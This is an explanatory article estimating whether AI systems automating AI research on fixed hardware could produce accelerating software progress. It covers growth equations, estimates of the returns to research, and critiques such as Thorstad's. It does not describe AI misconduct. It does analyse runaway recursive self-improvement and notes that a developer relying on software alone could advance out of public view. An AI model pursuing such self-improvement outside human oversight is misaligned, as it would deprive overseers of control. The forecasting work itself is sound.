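# The software-only singularity: how likely it is and how many orders of magnitude it would last

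## What a software-only singularity is and how its size is measured

A software-only singularity, which many writers call a software intelligence explosion, is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI software at an ever faster pace while the stock of computing hardware stays the same. AI systems do research that produces better AI software. The better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or faster or more capable ones, and those researchers find the next improvements. Progress accelerates if each round takes less time than the one before.

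In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use "software" to mean basically everything that improves AI apart from hardware: the neural network's design, the training method, the data, the prompts, and the "scaffolding" of programs that lets a model use tools or work alongside other models. The feedback loop is complete only when AI can do everything human researchers do at an AI company. Eth and Davidson call AI systems that can do this ASARA, short for AI Systems for AI R&D Automation.

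### From Good's machine to fixed hardware

The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine*, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". The argument shows that a loop exists but not that it speeds up, since each better machine might also be harder to design than the last. Eliezer Yudkowsky later framed the explosion in terms of growth rates, treating it as a problem of "cognitive reinvestment", in which a mind uses its ability to gain more ability.

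Good also did not specify which part of the machine improves. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design work of semiconductor companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC, so that existing factories make better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more factories. The loops have different delays, because training a new leading model takes about three months, producing a large stock of a new kind of chip takes many months, and building a new factory takes years.

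Davidson and his co-authors expect the loops to start in that order, each adding to the earlier ones, which gives three kinds of intelligence explosion. A software explosion needs only the software loop. An AI-technology explosion also needs AI-driven gains in chip design, and a full-stack explosion needs all three loops. An argument that the software loop is too weak by itself therefore doesn't rule out the other two kinds.

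Eth and Davidson grant that hardware will probably keep growing, but they hold it fixed to find out whether better software alone could sustain accelerating AI progress. If it could, slow chip manufacturing would offer no protection, and rules that track chips or set thresholds in computing power would soon go out of date. The AI safety researchers Greenblatt and Mallen argue that this also matters politically, because a developer that needs AI to multiply the world's chip production has to work with factories and foreign governments, in full view, before its systems become dangerous. It could skip that stage if it needed only better software.

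Greenblatt and Mallen also define a software-only singularity as faster-than-exponential growth that comes only from AI adding to the labour in software research, with the compute for that research fixed. The word "singularity" fits because software reaches infinity in a finite time in the simplest equations for such growth, though real software would hit limits first.

AI companies now often use the term "recursive self-improvement", which is looser than "software-only singularity". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* applies it to an AI system that, "given enough compute", designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". A company could reach that point while buying more chips every month, and its progress would not necessarily accelerate afterwards.

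### Four separate questions

People who argue over whether a software-only singularity "will happen" often have different questions in mind: whether progress accelerates at all, how fast it becomes, how many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) the acceleration lasts, and how much software improves in total.

A hypothetical example shows the difference between peak speed, the extent of the acceleration and the total gain. Suppose that, on fixed hardware, AI software takes twelve months to improve tenfold, then six months for the next tenfold improvement, then three, then six, then twelve, after which it stops improving. Progress peaks at four times its starting pace. It accelerates over the first three orders of magnitude, a factor of 1,000, but the total gain is five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000.

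Davidson and colleagues count progress as accelerating only when each step up in capability arrives sooner than the one before. Software that keeps doubling every three months isn't accelerating, because each doubling takes as long as the last. Whether progress accelerates depends on the returns to research, which economists write as r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research labour doubles. Progress accelerates if r is greater than 1.

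Research can speed up greatly without continuing to accelerate. Full automation could suddenly make it ten times faster, after which the pace could hold steady or slow. Davidson and colleagues would still call a large enough jump of this kind an "intelligence explosion", even if progress did not accelerate afterwards. If the first tenfold gain takes twelve months and the second takes eleven, progress has accelerated, but few people would call it an explosion.

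The length of the acceleration differs from the total gain because software has limits. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025) models the loop with returns to research that shrink as software approaches the best performance possible on the hardware. Under their middle estimate of the returns, progress speeds up for a few orders of magnitude and then slows, but software still improves a good deal after that.

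Some definitions also require a minimum size. In a discussion with readers of Greenblatt and Mallen, Greenblatt gives odds that a software-only singularity is feasible, counting only one that raises effective compute more than 500-fold above trend, which he equates with roughly five years of algorithmic progress. This is a stricter condition than r starting above 1.

### The units

An answer in orders of magnitude has to specify orders of magnitude of what. Most measurements concern training efficiency: how much less computing power a developer needs to train a model to a given level of ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute from it:

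effective compute = gain in training efficiency × physical training compute

If new methods make training five times as efficient, a run of 10²⁵ operations (FLOP) achieves as much as a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP did with the old methods, so its effective compute is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On fixed hardware, effective compute can grow only through efficiency, so a thousandfold gain in efficiency raises effective compute a thousandfold.

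Running efficiency concerns the compute needed to use a model after training. If it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies. It usually rises more slowly than training efficiency. Davidson and Houlden estimate that when training efficiency rises fourfold, running efficiency rises between twofold and fourfold. The lower figure follows because developers tend to increase model size and training data together. A quarter of the training compute therefore means half the model size and half the data, and only model size affects the compute needed to run the model.

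The feedback loop, though, depends on how much research the AI can do, so Davidson and Houlden measure software in equivalent parallel workers. On this measure, software doubles when an improvement helps AI research as much as doubling the number of AI copies would. Doubling training efficiency counts as more than one such doubling, because the developer can use it to train smarter AI researchers instead of running more of them. Small machine-learning experiments suggest it counts as about 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden use 2. They estimate that training efficiency has recently doubled every six months, so software measured in worker equivalents has doubled every three months.

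That factor of 2 is a consequential judgement. In his exchange with readers, Greenblatt first assumed that AI labour grows roughly in proportion to training efficiency. After Davidson replied, Greenblatt came to think it grows roughly with the square of training efficiency.

The most intuitive unit is a year of progress at recent rates. Davidson and Houlden take effective compute to have grown about tenfold a year, and they credit software and hardware with half an order of magnitude each, a factor of about 3.2. If hardware is held fixed, software has to supply the whole tenfold gain, so each year of overall progress takes two years' worth of software progress. "Three years of progress in one year" therefore means six years' worth of software gains. Davidson and colleagues also use a larger unit, the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 or from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which they equate with a factor of 1,000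 in effective compute.

The figures below express a thousandfold rise in training efficiency on fixed hardware in each of these units, assuming that the ratios above hold over the whole range.

| Unit | Size of the improvement |
|---|---|
| Effective compute | 1,000 times (3 orders of magnitude) |
| Running efficiency | about 30 to 1,000 times |
| Equivalent parallel AI workers | about 1,000,000 times (6 orders of magnitude) |
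| Overall progress at recent rates | 3 years |
| Software progress at recent rates | 6 years |
| GPT-sized jumps | 1 |

The six-year figure is approximate. On Davidson and Houlden's own inputs, a factor of 1,000 is ten doublings of six months each, which take five years. The difference between measuring in effective compute and in worker equivalents matters more, because two people could agree about everything that will happen and still report different sizes, one three orders of magnitude and the other six.

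### Why one unit can still give several sizes

Many algorithms help more when the training run is larger. Epoch AI describes experiments comparing the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The measured gain from an algorithm can therefore increase long after its discovery, as hardware grows. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that this extra gain would not occur on fixed hardware, so the smaller figure is the relevant one.

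Estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency also vary widely. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates about six times a year. Epoch's later overview gives a guess of ten, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports 16 to 60, based on tracking the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute so far. Other measures miss part of software progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers pretraining loss as a basis for limits on AI development. Pretraining loss measures how well a raw model compresses text, so it doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve science problems and write code.

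How much a "year of progress" represents depends on the period used as the baseline. Davidson and Houlden use the pace of 2020 to 2024, but progress may have sped up since. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that the evaluation group METR found Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly in late 2026 as a year earlier. Outsiders cannot fully check that figure because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the pace has doubled, three years of progress at the old rate would take a year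 and a half at the new one.

### What a million-fold gain would look like

In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt supposes that AI has just automated AI research and considers further gains in effective compute from software alone. He estimates that each tenfold gain would yield about three times as many copies of the AI, each thinking 1.25 times as fast and more capable by roughly 1.2 standard deviations of human ability within a profession. Six such gains would multiply effective compute by a million, yielding about 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking about four times as fast and about seven standard deviations more capable.

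Greenblatt starts from 20,000 AI researchers, each working at 50 times human speed and nearly as good as the best people in the field. Their raw labour equals that of a million human scientists. After the million-fold gain, there are 20 million of them working at 200 times human speed, equal to four billion scientists, and each is about six standard deviations above the best human. At Davidson and Houlden's rate of tenfold a year, the gain equals six years of overall progress. At Greenblatt's own rate, which is closer to fifteenfold, it equals five.

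Developers could choose a different split among copies, speed and ability. The estimate for ability is the least certain. Greenblatt bases it partly on exam results, where GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation above GPT-3.5 with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. Comparisons with human brain size, however, suggest several standard deviations for each tenfold gain. He also thinks extra ability could bring sharply diminishing returns not far beyond the human range.

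This uncertainty also affects estimates in worker equivalents. If each doubling of training efficiency is equivalent to two doublings of workers, a million-fold gain in effective compute is equivalent to a trillion-fold increase in workers. Greenblatt's extra copies and speed account for a factor of about 4,000. Superior ability would have to account for nearly all the rest, a factor in the hundreds of millions, and nobody has yet observed a researcher that capable to test the two-for-one ratio.

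## When AI research speeds itself up: the returns condition

Progress accelerates only if the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements. Eth and Davidson of Forethought illustrate this with a toy model in which one AI writes one research paper a month and the software's efficiency doubles after two papers, which takes two months. The same chips can then run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two AIs need three months for the six papers and four AIs need four and a half months for the 18, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

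Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. Two AIs write them in a month and a half, and if the number of papers needed keeps rising by half each time, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Improvements still get harder to find, but progress speeds up as long as each doubling of software takes less than twice as much research as the one before.

### The growth law

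Economists have a standard equation for this, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces to work by the economist Charles Jones in 1995. Davidson and Houlden of Forethought apply it to AI. Without the constants that set the units, it is:

dS/dt = R^λ × S^(1−β)

Here S is the level of software, dS/dt is the rate at which it improves, and R is the research input. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate, which determines how long a doubling takes:

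growth rate = R^λ × S^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) represents the losses from working in parallel, which occur because researchers duplicate one another's efforts and some work is hard to divide. If λ were 1, doubling the research input would double the pace. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6, so doubling the input raises the pace by only about half. The exponent β (beta) represents how much harder it gets to find improvements as software advances. At their value of 0.25, each doubling of software slows the growth produced by the same research input by about 16%.

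Research input itself combines labour, L, with compute for experiments, C:

R = L^α × C^(1−α)

The exponent α is labour's share, which Davidson and Houlden set at 0.5. If compute stays fixed, doubling the number of researchers then raises R by about 41%, and after the losses from parallel work the pace of progress rises by only 23%. The formula also makes the disputable assumption that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1, so extra labour can always partly make up for missing compute.

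So far the equations would fit human researchers equally well. Full automation changes where the labour comes from. Davidson and Houlden measure software in equivalent parallel workers, so on fixed chips a doubling of S is by definition a doubling of L. Replacing L with S, and treating C as a constant, gives:

growth rate = constant × S^(λα − β)

The term λα is the help from a larger workforce, and β is the drag from harder problems. Growth speeds up as software improves if λα is larger than β, or in other words if

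r = λα / β > 1

Davidson and Houlden's middle values give 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 1.2.

r is also the number of times software doubles when cumulative research labour doubles. When the number of human researchers grows at a steady rate and compute stays fixed, software can grow steadily only if the gain from extra labour (λα times the growth of labour) exactly offsets the drag (β times the growth of software). Software must therefore grow λα/β, or r, times as fast as labour, so economists can try to estimate r from the history of human research, before AI does any of it.

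### How quickly the doublings shorten

Doubling time is inversely proportional to the growth rate, so each doubling of software multiplies the doubling time by 2^(β − λα). Davidson and Houlden write p for λα, which is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when parallel labour doubles. Since β equals p/r, the rule becomes:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

If p = 0.3 and r = 2.5, then 1/r − 1 is −0.6, and multiplying by 0.3 gives −0.18. Since 2^(−0.18) is about 0.88, each doubling of software takes about 88% as long as the last, and the pace of progress doubles after every five or six doublings.

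The table below applies the rule to other values of r. In each case, p is 0.3, r stays constant, and the first doubling takes one month.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 15% longer | 3.5 months | 20 months |
| 1 | the same | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter | about 3 weeks | 8.6 months |
| 2.5 | 12% shorter | about 10 days | 6.1 months |

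At an r of 1.2, progress would accelerate only slightly. Its pace would double only after software had doubled 20 times, which is a million-fold improvement measured in worker equivalents.

Whether progress speeds up depends only on r, but p limits how sharply it does so. Even if improvements never got harder to find, which would make r infinite, each doubling would take 81% as long as the last with p at 0.3. Eth and Davidson ignore the losses from parallel work in their illustration, which means setting p at 1. With r at 3, a first doubling of one month is then followed by doublings of 19, 12 and 7.6 days, each taking 63% as long as the one before. With p at 0.3, each would take 87% as long.

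Progress can still be fast when r is below 1. In the same illustration, with an r of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

### A tenfold pace in 17 months

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the same law to estimate how soon progress could become ten times faster. It leaves out bottlenecks from compute and data, so α drops out and r is λ/β. It uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three subfields of AI research in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

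The difference between the exponents is 0.39. Each doubling of software therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. A tenfold pace needs about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine and assume that the first takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency:

4.5 months × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

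At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The calculation is conservative in one respect, because it assumes no initial speed-up from today's pace when automation arrives.

It is fragile in other respects. A λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, but Ord notes that in Jones's theory λ is at most 1, because researchers get in one another's way. The tenfold figure depends heavily on this. If r stays at Chan and colleagues' value of about 1.39 but p is 0.3, as Davidson and Houlden have it, each doubling takes 94% as long as the last, and reaching a tenfold pace takes about 40 doublings and six years. This dependence is a problem because, as Davidson and Houlden point out, the best available evidence is about the ratio r and is much less informative about the exponents that make it up.

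How software progress translates into research labour matters just as much. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call potentially questionable. If the number instead rose with the square of training efficiency, as Davidson and Houlden's conversion between the two units implies, the same λ and β would produce a tenfold pace in about six months.

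### Why the infinity is not a prediction

If each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the last, the doubling times add up to a finite total. With Chan and colleagues' numbers, the total is about 19 months, so the equation implies infinitely many doublings in the two months after progress reaches its tenfold pace.

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes this mathematical singularity will happen. As Chan and colleagues point out, some problems have to be solved in sequence, and hardware speed is limited. They add that economists have tested such models against growth of a few per cent a year, far slower than growth in an intelligence explosion. Ord thinks the equation can still be a good description for a while, just as an exponential curve describes a population well until it runs short of food or space. If the ceiling is many orders of magnitude away, the equation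 could hold over a very large range of software improvement, even if it takes little time to cross that range.

Whether growth reaches infinity also depends on mathematical details that have little to do with whether progress accelerates. If the rate of improvement is proportional to S × log(S), for example, growth is faster than exponential forever but never reaches infinity. The same is true if each round of improvement takes some minimum time, because only finitely many rounds can then fit into a year. Ord concludes that faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity is the default case. Progress could therefore accelerate even if software cannot become infinitely good by a particular date.

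The equation also doesn't show when acceleration would stop. If r is constant, acceleration continues forever when r is above 1 and never starts when it is below 1. Real returns must eventually fall below 1, because software has limits. A starting value above 1 implies only that the second doubling will be quicker than the first. How long acceleration lasts depends on how r changes as software improves, so two people who agree that r starts at 1.5 could expect acceleration to last for one order of magnitude or for eight. Even the tenfold calculation requires r to stay constant while software improves about 360-fold, or roughly two and a half orders of magnitude.

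### The objection from diminishing returns

Thorstad's philosophical critique *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) argues that predictions of an intelligence explosion rest on growth assumptions that their defenders have not supported. He disputes the hypothesis that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above that of the average human. Diminishing returns to research are among his most important reasons for doubt.

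Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy fish are caught first, and later catches take hours or days. In medicine, regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and fewer than one in the 2000s. He expects AI researchers to face the same problem, because the easy problems run out no matter who works on them. He argues that even a small decline in research productivity would become very large after many cycles of self-improvement.

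Much of the evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity, defined as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, has fallen in almost every area the paper studied, including crop yields, medicine and most of the firms in its data.

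But Bloom and colleagues tested whether a constant number of researchers can sustain constant exponential growth. They remark that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" They show that β in the growth law is above zero, whereas acceleration requires β to be smaller than λα.

In their best-known example, chip density grew about 35% a year while research productivity fell about 6.8% a year, so the number of researchers must have grown by about 6.8% a year to keep the pace steady. Dividing 35 by 6.8 gives an r of about 5, far above the threshold, even though this is the field economists cite most often to show that ideas are getting harder to find. The figure overstates the case for software, because Bloom and colleagues measure research by spending, which, as Chan and colleagues note, pays for equipment as well as people. An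 r for labour alone would be lower.

The main reply to Thorstad is that r already includes diminishing returns, weighed against a workforce that grows as software improves. Progress accelerates only if the workforce growth outweighs the diminishing returns. Thorstad is right that replacing people with AI doesn't replenish the supply of easy ideas, but it does increase the number of researchers. He defines diminishing productivity in terms of what a fixed amount of research produces, and in the feedback loop the amount of research isn't fixed. The objection also fails if diminishing returns compound, because the growth law already makes research harder with every doubling, and the workforce compounds too. Thorstad acknowledges that some models of explosive growth include diminishing returns.

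So progress doesn't necessarily slow down when ideas get harder to find. This reply is weaker against another of Thorstad's complaints, that defenders of the singularity offer local evidence for a global claim. He is criticizing the philosopher David Chalmers, who supports the idea of sustained growth by comparing Alan Turing's ability to design machines with an average person's. Thorstad objects that a single comparison from the early days of computing cannot show what happens after many rounds of improvement. Estimates of r use far more data, but that data also comes from one stretch of history, and projecting the estimates forward assumes that β stays the same at levels of software nobody has reached. Thorstad illustrates the risk with a 1960 model of world population, which fitted a hyperbolic curve to past data and implied an infinite population by 2026. Demographers now expect the population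 to level off at around 11 billion.

Eth and Davidson give reasons to expect a fairly stable relationship. In industries from shipbuilding to solar panels, each doubling of cumulative production has cut costs by a roughly constant percentage, sometimes for decades and over several orders of magnitude. They concede that this evidence is indirect, because it mostly concerns production rather than research, and that another relationship might describe AI better.

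The reply also does not specify what is growing. Ord notes that if S measures only how efficiently AI can do the work of a human researcher, the equations describe an explosion of labour rather than intelligence. He regards this as something of a lower bound, because AI could also do research on making itself smarter. Even so, a data centre could satisfy the growth law by running ever more copies of the same AI researcher without making it any smarter, and this would not answer Thorstad's doubts about machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

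## What the historical data say about returns to research

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input over the same years. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given test score halves every 9 months, while the number of researchers doubles every 12.5 months. Software efficiency then doubles about 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers, so r is about 1.4. Because the estimate uses only growth rates, a count that misses half of all researchers gives the same r as a complete one, as long as the missing half grows as fast as the rest.

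The method assumes that software improved at a steady pace. If the pace rose, research input grew faster than was needed to offset the increasing difficulty of the problems, and the true r is higher than the ratio. The method also needs a measure of all the inputs that contributed to the progress, which is hard to get because AI companies have added chips as well as people, and ideas spread between companies, universities and fields.

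### Estimates from chess, vision and language models

Computer chess has the best data on progress because chess programs have ratings, which let researchers track improvement over time. Ho and Whitfill point out that for most other areas of AI, researchers have only an average rate. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimate r for chess at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, converts this into a range of 0.53 to 1.12. These figures suggest that r is below 1, the threshold for acceleration, but they don't rule out a higher value. Chess is also a narrow task, so it may be a poor guide to AI research in general.

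For computer vision, Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times whenever the number of researchers doubled. Ho and Whitfill later made new estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research input by counting papers in OpenAlex, an index of academic publications, and took the rate of software progress in each field from earlier studies. Because they had only one average rate per field instead of a yearly series, they had to use Bayesian inference, starting from broad assumptions under which steady exponential growth is the typical result. The estimated ranges are wide, and with so little data they still depend partly on the starting assumptions.

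| Field | Source | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | Epoch AI | about 1.4 | |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | Ho and Whitfill | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Language models matter most for a software-only singularity, and their range of estimated returns is the only one entirely above 1. But that range depends on paper counts, and much of the work on language models is done by people training models inside companies, many of whom publish little. Counting papers on language also leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the Transformer's residual connections, which owe a lot to work in computer vision.

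Ho and Whitfill suspect that counting only research at AI companies understates r, because academic research has probably grown more slowly. Including it would lower the measured growth of input and raise the estimate of r. Chan and colleagues, who describe the measure as a count of unique authors, think the estimate could be too high or too low. The field may be defined too narrowly, which leaves out people who contributed, or too broadly, which includes people who didn't. Either mistake distorts the estimate if the number of people wrongly excluded or included grew at a different rate from the number of other contributors.

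### How fast software is improving now

The numerator of r is as uncertain as the denominator. Tadepalli, whose own estimate of r is 1.07, collects several measurements of the numerator. Across 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to train a model to a given level halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7 times a year. The compute needed to run a model at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions has fallen about 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8. Researchers inferred the second figure from the prices of a small set of open models over a short period, after removing the effect of better hardware. It is more relevant to the feedback loop, though, because running efficiency determines how many AI researchers a company can keep at work.

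*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues (December 2025), gives a more recent and much higher estimate of about six times a year. Because r depends on growth rates, going from 2.7-fold to sixfold a year multiplies r by 1.8 if research input grew equally fast in both cases, so an r of 0.7 would become about 1.3. By contrast, a study that retrained older network designs found a total gain of only about 2.6 times from 2012 to 2023 after excluding improvements that help mainly at large scale.

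Evidence from inside the companies favours the higher figures. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and Kaplan adds that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. If those overestimates have grown over time, outsiders have attributed to chips some progress that came from software. This evidence doesn't determine r, however. Algorithms could account for most of the progress either because research is very productive or because companies are doing much more of it.

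The assumption of a steady pace also looks doubtful. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If software drove this acceleration, the simple ratio understates r. But AI now does some of the research. Chan and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that in March 2026 AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work by itself, with people supervising only in broad terms, and that by August the share was 26%. A count of human staff excludes this labour, so it understates the growth of research input and overstates r. Estimates that rely on data from before 2025 avoid this problem, but they describe a period when software may have been improving more slowly.

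### Compute grew at the same time

A software-only singularity would happen with a fixed amount of hardware, but every historical estimate comes from years when the amount of hardware was growing quickly. Some of the progress attributed to researchers in these estimates came from their ability to run more and larger experiments.

Ho and Whitfill address this with a second calculation, which uses OpenAI's staff and computing budget from 2022 to 2025 in place of paper counts. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and compute about 3.7-fold, while software improved about threefold. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.85, 1.3 and 1.1. To combine staff and compute into one measure of input, they need a weight for each, which they take from spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget included about $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, so compute's share was 59%. A fuller accounting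 raises it to about 75%, and they use 67%, the average of the two. Software growth divided by input growth is then

1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This value of r applies when the workforce and the number of chips grow together. If only the workforce grows, r is multiplied by labour's weight of one-third and falls to about 0.3.

The same correction applies to the estimates from paper counts if papers reflect the combined input of people and machines. It cuts the estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63 and the one for vision from 1.26 to 0.42. Even the top of the range for language models falls from 3.21 to 1.07. In their main text, Ho and Whitfill present estimates that mostly favour acceleration, but in an appendix they explain why all the central values might be below 1 on fixed hardware.

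But the correction assumes that an AI trained with twice the efficiency does the work of only two of its predecessors. Davidson's different assumption largely explains why he reaches a different answer.

### Davidson's chain of adjustments

Davidson and Houlden of Forethought start from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, which they consider the best data available, and make five adjustments to fit it to AI research on fixed hardware. These change the estimate to 2.8, then 4, 3, 1.7 and finally 1.2.

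The first adjustment is for smarter AI. The historical estimate counts doublings of training efficiency. Davidson and Houlden treat each one as equivalent to two doublings of research labour, because more efficient training also produces more capable AI researchers. This raises r from 1.4 to 2.8.

Davidson and Houlden next multiply their estimate by 1.45, which gives 4, to account for improvements made after the main training run. These include fine-tuning, better prompts and tools built around the model, which the vision data leave out. Such improvements can matter a great deal, as with the early reasoning model o1, but repeatedly improving the same underlying model may bring steeply diminishing returns. In an exchange with Greenblatt, Davidson said the multiplier could be anywhere between 1 and 2.

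Davidson and Houlden then lower the estimate to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing. They don't lower it further because they argue that the most useful experiments are close in size to the training runs of leading models. Those runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so researchers today can't run many more such experiments than before. Improvements made after training also need less compute to test. Ho and Whitfill's correction for the same problem removes two-thirds of the estimate, while Davidson and Houlden's removes a quarter. With the larger cut and everything else unchanged, the final estimate would be about 0.5.

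The fall from 3 to 1.7 corrects for a different effect of growing hardware. Each increase in scale has let researchers look for algorithms that nobody could have tried before, and on fixed hardware they would run out of these new, easy ideas. To estimate the effect, Davidson and Houlden compare two estimates of progress on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Epoch found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI, which held the level of performance fixed, found that it doubled every 16 months. Multiplying 3 by 9/16 gives 1.7. This attributes the whole difference between the two studies to hardware scale, although they also used different methods.

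The last adjustment allows for returns getting worse before full automation arrives. Returns diminish more steeply in most fields than they have in software, so the same may happen in software. Davidson and Houlden assume that software is about ten orders of magnitude from its limits and that r falls linearly to zero as software approaches them, by 0.17 per order of magnitude. Three orders of magnitude of progress by 2030 would lower r by about 0.5, to 1.2.

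Only the starting value and, more loosely, the correction for hardware scale are based directly on measurements of AI progress. The allowance for smarter AI is based on small experiments and studies of people, none of which involved AI doing frontier research. The other three adjustments are judgements. The final one is sensitive to the pace of progress. If software improved sixfold a year, it would improve by nearly five orders of magnitude in the time that Davidson and Houlden allow for three. The same rule would then lower r to 0.9, though faster progress might also mean the starting value was too low.

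The final 1.2 is close to the original 1.4 only because large increases and large reductions nearly cancel. Davidson and Houlden use an uncertainty range of a factor of three in each direction, from 0.4 to 3.6, and this width is also a judgement. They spread probability evenly across the range on a log scale. About 58% of the distribution lies above 1, so they estimate a roughly 60% chance that progress accelerates after full automation.

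### Greenblatt's calculation and its correction

Greenblatt started from progress in language models instead. He assumed that algorithms had been improving about 3.5-fold a year while research compute grew fourfold and research labour 1.6-fold. For the labour figure, he started with a quality-adjusted workforce that doubled each year, then discounted that growth because adding researchers helps less than speeding up the existing ones by the same factor. He guessed that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly. This implies a weight of 0.4 on compute, since 10^0.4 is about 2.5, and leaves 0.6 for labour.

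His first attempt suggested that doubling labour would multiply the rate of algorithmic progress by 2.3. He compared this with a threshold of 2 and concluded that the numbers leaned towards a software-only singularity. A commenter found an error. Greenblatt had divided one year's growth factor for software by one year's growth factor for inputs, and the result of that division depends on the length of the period. The same trends measured over a month would have given a different answer. Dividing growth rates avoids the problem:

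growth of input = 0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6 ≈ 0.84

return to all inputs = ln 3.5 / 0.84 ≈ 1.5

return to labour alone = 0.6 × 1.5 ≈ 0.9

So progress would slow slightly after full automation. Greenblatt accepted the correction. If software progress is fourfold a year, the result is 0.99, almost exactly at the threshold.

This version assumes that research labour doubles whenever algorithmic efficiency doubles. If each doubling of efficiency is instead worth two doublings of labour, and nothing else changes, r is 1.8 and progress accelerates strongly. The guess about compute matters less. If cutting compute to a tenth would slow researchers by a factor of 3 instead of 2.5, r is 0.7 with the one-for-one conversion and 1.4 with two-for-one, so each value stays on the same side of the threshold as before.

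Other calculations depend similarly on the conversion. The table gives their results, recomputed with compute held fixed, and shows how many doublings of labour one doubling of efficiency must be worth for r to reach 1.

| Calculation | r if worth one doubling | r if worth two | Doublings needed for r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, corrected | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Davidson and Houlden, full chain | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
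| Ho and Whitfill, language-model papers | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.3 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| The same, with software improving sixfold a year | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

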